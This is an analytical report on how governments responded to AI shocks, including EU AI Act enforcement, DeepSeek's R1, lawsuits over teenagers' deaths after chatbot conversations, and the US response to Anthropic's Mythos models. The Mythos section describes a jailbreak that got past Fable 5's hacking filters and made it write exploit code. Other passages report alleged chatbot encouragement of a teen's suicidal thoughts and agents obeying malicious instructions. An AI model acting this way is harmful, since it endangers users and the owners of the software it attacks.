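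The AI Act has not yet been fully tested as a lasting institution, because public attention to AI has not faded. It also faces pressure from the United States. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in 2026, Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned that it would pay a high price. European officials may hesitate to use the AI Act against American companies.

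### The first months of enforcement

The general-purpose rules applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, get access to models for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control and cyberattacks among the large-scale risks that developers must address, and describes a secure channel for whistleblowers.

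The AI Office is small for this task, with 38 people on its safety team and 34 on its compliance team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, but the hires depend on the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models and act without waiting for a major incident.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. Companies whose models pose systemic risks got extra questions. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. The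 Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). By 4 December, Bloomberg had reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

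## AlphaGo and DeepSeek: breakthroughs from a rival country

ChatGPT, an American product, set off a race mainly among American companies. In two other AI shocks, the breakthrough came from a rival country. AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017, and in July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model about as good as the best OpenAI was then selling, and American technology shares fell sharply. Much of the supposed response to each of these "Sputnik moments", as commentators called them, had begun before the shock.

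### AlphaGo and the Chinese plan

AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player ranked first in the world, three games to none. On 20 July the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, the plan's 2020 target meant a tenfold increase in the core AI industry's output in three years.

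There is little direct evidence that AlphaGo prompted the plan. Two unnamed professors who had advised the government told the New York Times that the defeats had played a role, according to Quartz. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) and an August article from the think tank CNAS (2017) based their Sputnik comparison on the same New York Times story. The investor Kai-Fu Lee then popularised the comparison in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. An extract published by the Asia Society stresses that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke's last game.

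Two months is too short to write a national plan, and there are clear signs that officials started earlier. In July 2015 the State Council had already made AI a priority of its "Internet Plus" programme. In March 2017, before the Ke Jie match, science minister Wan Gang said a national AI plan was being drafted. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) had proposed research on big data, crowd intelligence, "cross-media" intelligence, human-machine hybrids and autonomous systems, all of which reappeared in the plan. The government later made Pan head of the plan's advisory committee, according to the Georgetown University research centre CSET.

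The Lee Sedol match is harder to rule out as an influence. Pan wrote that AlphaGo's victory had shocked the media, although he gave more weight to the spread of the internet and sensors and to demand from cities and manufacturers. Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* reports that Jeffrey Ding, who wrote the Future of Humanity Institute report, called the 2016 match a "watershed moment" because people all over China could watch it. The authorities blocked live coverage of Ke Jie's defeat a year later. The White House had published an AI research plan in October 2016, and Ding's report found that Chinese officials used American AI strategy as a reference point.

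Officials also had domestic reasons to want a plan. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) describes a science ministry that was losing influence and used AI to stay relevant. It calls the plan a long wish list, "not a moonshot", with many items about health care for an ageing population, city transport and better government services. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) adds that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. AlphaGo probably helped Pan and the ministry get attention for a programme they already wanted, much as Sputnik helped the supporters of federal aid to schools.

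The plan in turn alarmed the United States. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to the plan's publication. In 2021 a national commission led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt cited China's plans when it recommended more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. One government's response to a shock became a reason for its rival to speed up, as had happened between Sputnik and the Cuban missile crisis.

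### What R1 showed

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, and DeepSeek charged less than a twentieth of OpenAI's price. Anyone could download the model and read how DeepSeek had trained it.

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on, at $5.6 million. That figure covered only the final training run, not research, earlier experiments or the purchase of chips, but many people concluded from it that China had caught up for almost nothing. R1 did show that a Chinese company could get within months of the American leaders despite restrictions on its chip supply.

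Investors took a week to react. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17%, wiping out nearly $600 billion (Kahn, 2025, *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*). At first, investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips and that spending would fall. President Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries" (Meyer, 2025, Fortune), but also said that cheaper methods were a good thing.

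The American labs drew conclusions that suited them. Sam Altman of OpenAI called R1 impressive and promised to release some products sooner. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that DeepSeek's costs were in line with the existing trend and that R1 made export controls on chips more important.

### Three responses and their dates

The United States responded to DeepSeek by spending more on AI, relaxing its domestic rules, and restricting the Chinese supplier. People often describe this response as a single decision to race, but a government can do any of the three alone, and the dates show that DeepSeek influenced some more than others.

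| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1, and Trump revokes Biden's AI order |
| 21 January | OpenAI and its partners announce the Stargate investment plan |
| 23 January | Trump orders his officials to write an AI action plan |
| 27 January | Nvidia loses nearly $600 billion in market value |
| 30 January | Italy's privacy regulator orders DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data |
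| 10–11 February | Governments meet at the Paris summit |
| April | The United States requires a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China |
| 23 July | The White House publishes the action plan |

The evidence that DeepSeek affected spending is weak. Stargate, a plan to put $500 billion of private money into data centres over four years, was announced six days before share prices fell on 27 January and must have taken months to arrange. Microsoft and Meta had also announced very large 2025 budgets by then. Alphabet and Amazon announced theirs in early February, but with their scheduled quarterly results and after a year of steeply rising spending. DeepSeek gave the companies a reason to spend less, but they kept to their plans.

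The new administration had also decided to relax the rules before R1 was released. The Republican platform had promised in 2024 to repeal Biden's order. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, later justified the revocation by saying R1 showed that Trump had been right. Companies had argued for years that regulation would help foreign rivals. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would leave Americans behind Chinese competitors. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds that industry witnesses often appealed to national rivalry in the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024. Transformer reports that opponents of SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests, warned in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

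The action plan of July 2025 begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It set out to remove regulations, speed up the building of data centres, discourage states from regulating AI and increase military purchases of AI. OpenAI's suggestions for the plan had mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules. DeepSeek probably made such arguments more persuasive, but lawmakers did not always accept them. Three weeks before the plan came out, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In September California passed a law requiring leading developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The White House's policy framework of March 2026 again concentrated on overriding state rules, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2026).

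### Restricting the supplier

DeepSeek most clearly affected restrictions against China, though these also predated it. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the United States limited exports of advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the limits in 2023 and 2024. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. Opponents of the controls said R1 proved that they had failed. Supporters replied that the controls had come too late and should go further.

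Within days of the market fall, the leaders of the House committee on China cited DeepSeek when they asked the administration to restrict the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia was still allowed to sell there. The government did so in April, which cost Nvidia several billion dollars in unsold stock. This was the restriction most closely linked to DeepSeek, and the government reversed it about three months later, in July. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200, with conditions. Sacks had argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own, and Nvidia wanted the sales.

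Bans on the app were easier to keep because governments gave up almost nothing by imposing them. Texas banned it from state government devices on 31 January, and Australia, Taiwan and several South Korean ministries did the same within about a week. Officials mostly cited privacy, since DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the authorities can demand it. The bans did not affect the downloadable model, R1, which Microsoft began offering on its own cloud service two days after the market fell.

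### Europe and the Paris summit

European regulators used laws they already had. Italy's privacy authority acted under the EU's data protection law after DeepSeek told it that European law did not apply to the company. Regulators in Ireland and France sent DeepSeek questions. This fits the pattern Wilkinson and colleagues found in earlier crises.

Many European politicians found R1 encouraging because it seemed to show that a latecomer without the biggest budget could compete. At the Paris summit, two weeks after the market fell, President Macron promoted €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion. Macron compared the French figure with Stargate, the American investment plan, which may have mattered more to him than R1.

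The Paris summit was the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park, and it gave much less attention to catastrophic risks. US Vice President JD Vance told the other governments that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and warned them against cheap technology from authoritarian countries. China signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. France had named the meeting the AI Action Summit and planned its broader agenda in 2024, so DeepSeek was not to blame for the change of emphasis.

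### The accusation of copying

In September 2026 three American security agencies offered another explanation of DeepSeek's success. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse DeepSeek and five other companies of collecting answers from American models on a huge scale to train their own, a technique called distillation. They say the companies used resellers to get around geographical restrictions and broke the American companies' terms of use, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data.

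OpenAI had made a similar accusation in January 2025, and it may well be true. But the agencies' list of models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3 includes Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which all came out after January 2025 and so could have contributed only to later versions. Only the older models on the list, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, could have helped produce the R1 that alarmed investors.

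China's commerce ministry called US accusations of distillation groundless, and said that developers everywhere use the technique and that China would retaliate if the United States acted against its companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July, Beijing had already accused American companies of training on Chinese models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*).

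Twenty months after DeepSeek released R1, people still disagreed about how the company had made it, and their answers support different policies. If its engineers had found cheaper methods, Americans needed to do better research, but if they had copied American models, American companies needed to keep them out. In line with the second explanation, the agencies advised American companies to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive and share intelligence about them. These measures protect trade secrets but do little to make AI safer.

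### Safety work after the two shocks

Neither AlphaGo nor R1 led directly to a lasting safety institution. China's 2017 plan promised laws, ethical standards and ways of supervising AI. China has since adopted binding rules, and since August 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. But the chatbot rules came six years after the plan and nine months after ChatGPT, and much of their purpose is to control political content. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks China has kept its AI regulation lenient to give its companies an advantage.

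After R1, the American action plan gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, the job of examining Chinese models. In September 2025 the centre reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to obey malicious instructions. This was real safety testing, and rivalry gave a hostile administration a reason to keep paying for it, but the centre gained no power over American developers. At the time of the Paris summit, China presented a counterpart to the Western safety institutes, a network of existing research groups without regulatory powers. Its founders had been working on it before R1 came out.

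### Does talk of a race reduce support for rules?

Politicians who invoke China seem to assume that voters will accept fewer safeguards to beat it. The closest experiment, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, dates from before ChatGPT. It randomly assigned Americans to read one of three short news articles or none. One article argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and one of these also appealed to common humanity. The article about staying ahead made little difference. The warning without that appeal, which quoted Elon Musk, reduced agreement with more military spending on AI by 27%.

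The experiment is weak evidence that talk of a race has no effect, because everyone in it, including those who read no article, was first told that an AI arms race was beginning. The comparison group had therefore already heard much of the message. The questions were also about military spending and cooperation with China, not rules for American companies.

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked about restrictions. After people considered that China might lead in AI, support for developing AI as fast as possible rose 14 points, but only to 33%. The poll had no comparison group that wasn't told about China, so some of the rise could come from asking the same question twice.

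In ordinary polls, Americans want both to stay ahead and to have rules. *A 'Sputnik Moment'?* (Issues & Insights, 2025) reports a poll taken soon after R1's release, in which most people feared losing the lead to China and supported more government investment. But Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of voters in March 2025 preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive. A majority gave a similar answer in April 2026, when the question mentioned giving up the lead to China. Small differences in wording can greatly change the answers to such questions, but there is no sign that DeepSeek turned the public against regulation.

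Fear of falling behind may affect developers more than voters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their risk of a setback if they won. Both preregistered predictions failed. Players took no fewer risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% instead of 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

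When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. A stronger pattern was that players took risks after their opponent had just done so. The game did not mention countries, and players risked only a small payment. If developers behave the same way, what a rival does about safety may matter more than how far ahead it is.

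## Chatbots and the deaths of teenagers

In 2024 American parents began to sue AI companies over the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Unlike AlphaGo and R1, which injured nobody, these deaths were harm shocks, and people could name the victims, the products and the companies. The companies were American, so politicians had no foreign rival to worry about. By September 2026 twelve states had passed laws on "companion chatbots", which can keep up something like a friendship with the user. The courts had still not decided whether a chatbot had caused any of the deaths.

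### What the families allege and what courts have decided

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a character on Character.AI, an app that offers chatbots with invented personalities. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which had hired its founders and licensed its technology. Other families also sued, including the family of Juliana, a Colorado girl who started using chatbots at 13 and died within a year, as McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*.

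In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine of California sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, who had died in April at age 16. They say ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies causing his death and says ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times. By December 2026, the company faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, not all of them about deaths, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

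In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's case go ahead. The companies had argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech. The judge declined to accept this at such an early stage and allowed Garcia to argue that the app was a defectively designed product. The ruling encouraged later plaintiffs, but it did not address causation, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case has to assume the plaintiff's account is true. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death. The question is also open for ChatGPT. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families who were still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

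Causation will be difficult to prove, because a suicide usually has several causes. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute told a conference panel that the problem is even harder for private conversations with a model than for social media. The families often have a written record of what the chatbot said, but the defendants can quote from it too.

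The company whose product a teenager was using is known, but nobody has proved that the product changed the outcome. Politicians did not wait for proof. Senator Steve Padilla's office stated as fact in *A Victory for Children* that Adam Raine lost his life "after coaching by ChatGPT".

### Congress, the FTC and California's first law

The public learned of Sewell's death eight months after it happened and of Adam's after four months, when their parents sued. As with thalidomide in 1962, people who wanted a remedy had some control over when the news came out.

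The US federal government responded twice within a week in September 2025. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children and what they tell parents. The seven included OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The FTC used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies are slow. The FTC began one on social media and video services in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

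On 16 September Matthew Raine, Garcia and a third parent testified before a Senate subcommittee. Six weeks later Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. Congress had still not passed a chatbot law by 31 August 2026. That day *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026), written by OpenAI's head of global policy, cited "the absence of federal action" as a reason for California to act.

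California moved faster because it already had a bill. Padilla and another state senator had introduced SB 243 in January 2025, after Garcia's lawsuit but before Adam Raine died. According to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*, his death drew attention to the bill, as did leaked Meta documents that reportedly described "romantic" chats between the company's chatbot and children. Two weeks after the Raines sued, the state Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 1, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October. The publicity may have helped the bill pass, but it did not protect the strongest provisions. The Assembly had significantly narrowed the bill and removed a requirement for outside audits, according to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025).

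The law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), applies to anyone who offers Californians a chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that only do customer service or business tasks, characters that can talk only about a video game, and simple voice assistants. Companies must:

- tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person could be misled;
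- keep and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service;
- remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content;
- report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services.

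Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages and $1,000 per violation. The duties towards minors had an obvious weakness, because they applied only if the company knew the user's age.

### Adam's Law

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, saying it might in effect stop minors from using chatbots at all. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group behind that bill, then planned a ballot measure. OpenAI prepared a competing one, and in January 2026 the two organizations agreed to support a single measure. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety* called this a surprising turn, since OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the group's bill the year before. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the joint measure required companies to check ages, give parents more control and stop simulated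 romances with children.

Similar rules became law in September 2026 as SB 1119, which legislators named Adam's Law. The state Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. The Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Maria Raine holding a photograph of her son at an event on 10 September, the day Newsom signed the bill.

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies to either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. Companies must assess the risks to children before they release a new chatbot. If they find a credible and imminent threat of suicide, they must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Public prosecutors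 can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue over some of the duties.

The law also brings back outside audits. Large companies need one by January 2029 and another every two years after that, but those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The law also seems to leave a gap in protection, because it repeals SB 243's special duties towards minors in January 2027 but most of the replacements start in July.

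Companies changed some products before the law required it. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and later began estimating users' ages. On 18 August 2026, two weeks before the vote on Adam's Law, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. A company can reverse these changes, but Adam's Law will make some of the protections compulsory.

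| Response | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| FTC inquiry | A study begun in September 2025, which imposes no safety rules |
| GUARD Act | Congress had passed no chatbot law by the end of August |
| SB 243 | In force since January 2026 |
| Adam's Law | Signed, with most duties starting in July 2027 |
| Laws in eleven other states | In force in New York and Hawaii, starting in 2027 in the other nine |
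| Lawsuits by nine states against OpenAI | Florida sued in June and eight more states in October |

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts 12 state laws. Legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026), so most did not become law.

### Why these deaths changed the law

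Psychologists use the term "identifiable victim effect" for people's tendency to do more for one named person than for many anonymous ones. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people gave about twice as much money after reading about one hungry girl as after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. But when Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment in 2023 with many more participants, they found no such difference.

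Having identifiable victims is a political advantage regardless of that experiment. Garcia and the Raines could testify, sue, meet legislators and stand beside them at a signing, which nobody can do for the future victims of a catastrophe. Children are also unusually sympathetic victims. Gill Whitehead of Oxford University, who spoke on the same panel as Strait, described society's "very low tolerance for harm to children".

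The parents also had experienced allies. Paediatricians and Common Sense Media supported SB 243, while a coalition led by the trade group TechNet opposed it, according to the California Legislature. Child safety appeals to both parties. President Trump's order of December 2025 sought a federal law to override state rules on AI but made an exception for child protection. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

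These allies had spent years arguing about social media and could reuse that work. When a phone or app store cannot supply a user's age, Adam's Law uses the standard from California's 2024 social media law (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The attorneys general copied their cases against Meta, which had led to a $942 million settlement. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. That may be easier to prove than the cause of a particular death.

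The new rules also required fairly little of the industry. They do not restrict how companies train models, and most of them do not affect what adults can do with a chatbot. A company that keeps children off its chatbot avoids almost all of the requirements in Adam's Law. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, though the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version, according to the California Legislature (2026). McQue reports that Google helped write chatbot laws in several states while seeking exemptions for some of its products. Three days before Adam's Law passed, legislators narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue. Gizmodo could not establish whether OpenAI had influenced that change.

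### The Grok images

Officials acted faster when the harm was public. Around the start of 2026, people on Elon Musk's social network, X, used its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images from photographs of women and, in some cases, children. In January Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations under existing laws. Musk's company xAI restricted the feature within weeks. It was much easier to link the harm to the chatbot than in the suicide cases, because Grok posted many of the images under its own name and the images were themselves the harm. That summer the EU also added a ban on systems that make such images to the AI Act. Almost nobody defended undressing people in images without their consent, whereas any American state that tried to ban chatbots for teenagers that quickly would have faced a fight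 over their legitimate uses.

### One use of AI

One objection to the chatbot laws is that they regulate a single use of AI, not the development of more powerful models. A company could meet every requirement of Adam's Law with a model that helps an adult carry out a cyberattack. Legislators might also feel that they have dealt with AI, and companies can support child safety while resisting broader duties. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* describes OpenAI's support for limits on developers' liability after a disaster.

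Supporters can reply that the laws create habits and offices that governments can later use for other dangers. California's attorney general must set up a public system for complaints about companion chatbots by 2028 and will receive summaries of the audits. The day before he signed Adam's Law, Newsom signed two bills on independent checks of AI systems generally, one of which creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. Child-safety audits could give those auditors regular work. The state lawsuits already extend beyond children to "rogue" agents, and Iowa's has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

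The reply is plausible, but the evidence for it is still thin. No court has ruled on Iowa's claim, and checking time limits and crisis messages takes different skills from testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Officials will also learn little from SB 243's annual reports, since a high number of crisis referrals could mean either that many users are in danger or that the company is good at noticing them. The California governor's office (2025) announced the state's law on frontier models two weeks before Newsom signed SB 243, so the frontier law did not grow out of the chatbot laws. The FDA's powers did grow after its 1938 law, but only 24 years later, following a second disaster.

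## Claude Mythos: a domestic model that alarmed security officials

The chatbot laws left developers free to build models as powerful as they liked. The Trump administration had promised them much the same freedom, but in June 2026 it forced two of the most capable American models off the market. The administration changed its approach because Anthropic announced in April that its new model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. This shock came from a domestic model that had not injured anyone.

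### What Anthropic announced

Whoever first finds an unknown software flaw can either repair it or use it to break in. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had remained for 27 years in an operating system known for its security.

Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to fix as many flaws as they could before other developers had a comparable model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

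This was a capability shock, like the release of ChatGPT, but this time the developer announced the danger. Anthropic had a commercial reason to do so, since warning that a model is too powerful to release also advertises it. But the maintainers of the affected software had patched the flaws that Anthropic described in detail, so there was evidence for the claim beyond the company's own word. Bracy reports that Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute said the institute was seeing a similar change in its own tests. Strait said cyberattacks had always taken money, time and expertise, and AI was reducing the need for all three. He added that the institute's simulated targets might lack some real-world defences.

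### The June order

The government first expanded the testing it was already doing. In early May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change for a White House that had put speed first. The same day, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models.

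In late May, Trump abruptly postponed signing an AI executive order after the White House had invited leading AI executives to attend (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Gizmodo reported that the draft would have let companies give the government access to a model up to 90 days before its wider release. The version he signed on 2 June allows access up to 30 days before the first outside partners get the model.

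The text of Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
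2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on meets that standard.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government early access.
4. The developer and the government together choose the "trusted partners" who get the model before everyone else.

The order also states that nothing in this process authorises mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have required permits anyway without a law from Congress.

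Anthropic had spent about ten weeks working with officials on the approach behind the order. Developers had also been voluntarily giving the government access for testing since before Trump took office. The administration could build on this practice, but it had no worked-out plan for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, blamed the administration's earlier dismissal of the risks. He told Politico, as quoted by PYMNTS, that there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts".

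### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, had filters that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went to a small group of partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The order relied on export controls, which governments normally use to keep weapons and sensitive technology from other countries.

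The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's filters. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic thought this was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and write the same code. Anthropic ran that comparison itself and had an interest in the result. Still, if the comparison is right, the government withdrew a product for doing what competing products could also do.

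Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day. In return, according to 9to5Mac, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, report malicious use and work with officials on how to handle future releases.

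OpenAI had a similar experience without a formal order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government had approved each company, and OpenAI had expected a gradual release but not such a strict one. OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, writing that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, but it objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". In early July the administration approved a general release.

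### Rules that only some companies have read

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. Three days later officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, which agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026). The administration then declined to publish it. The tests and thresholds are secret for security reasons, but the framework itself is not classified, according to The Next Web.

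Companies that officials did not invite to the meeting know little about the framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry in the industry that these companies may not volunteer for review for that reason. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that officials largely left out the developers of open-source models. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued on 1 September to obtain the framework's text and the legal reasoning behind it (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, 2026). The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release the framework.

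### Is it a licensing system?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes the fullest case that the government now licenses AI models in practice. Its author, Conner, works for the Center for American Progress, the liberal think tank that published it, and is sharply critical of Trump. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the government now sets the standard a model has to meet, influences who gets it first and has a say in when the public can use it. Every developer also knows what happened to Anthropic. Conner worries that a president could quietly approve a friend's model and hold up a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election.

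The free-market critic Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute also called it a de facto licensing regime, according to Semafor. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that it is the worst kind, because the government acted after the release and had no agreed threshold for danger. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" that year, after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. That made it hard to tell whether officials were worried about Fable or wanted to punish Anthropic.

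The administration denies that it licenses anything. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, CNBC reported in July that the government would have to approve the companies' lists of early partners through Gold Eagle, an AI cyber-defence programme. A White House official replied that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" (Quartz, 2026).

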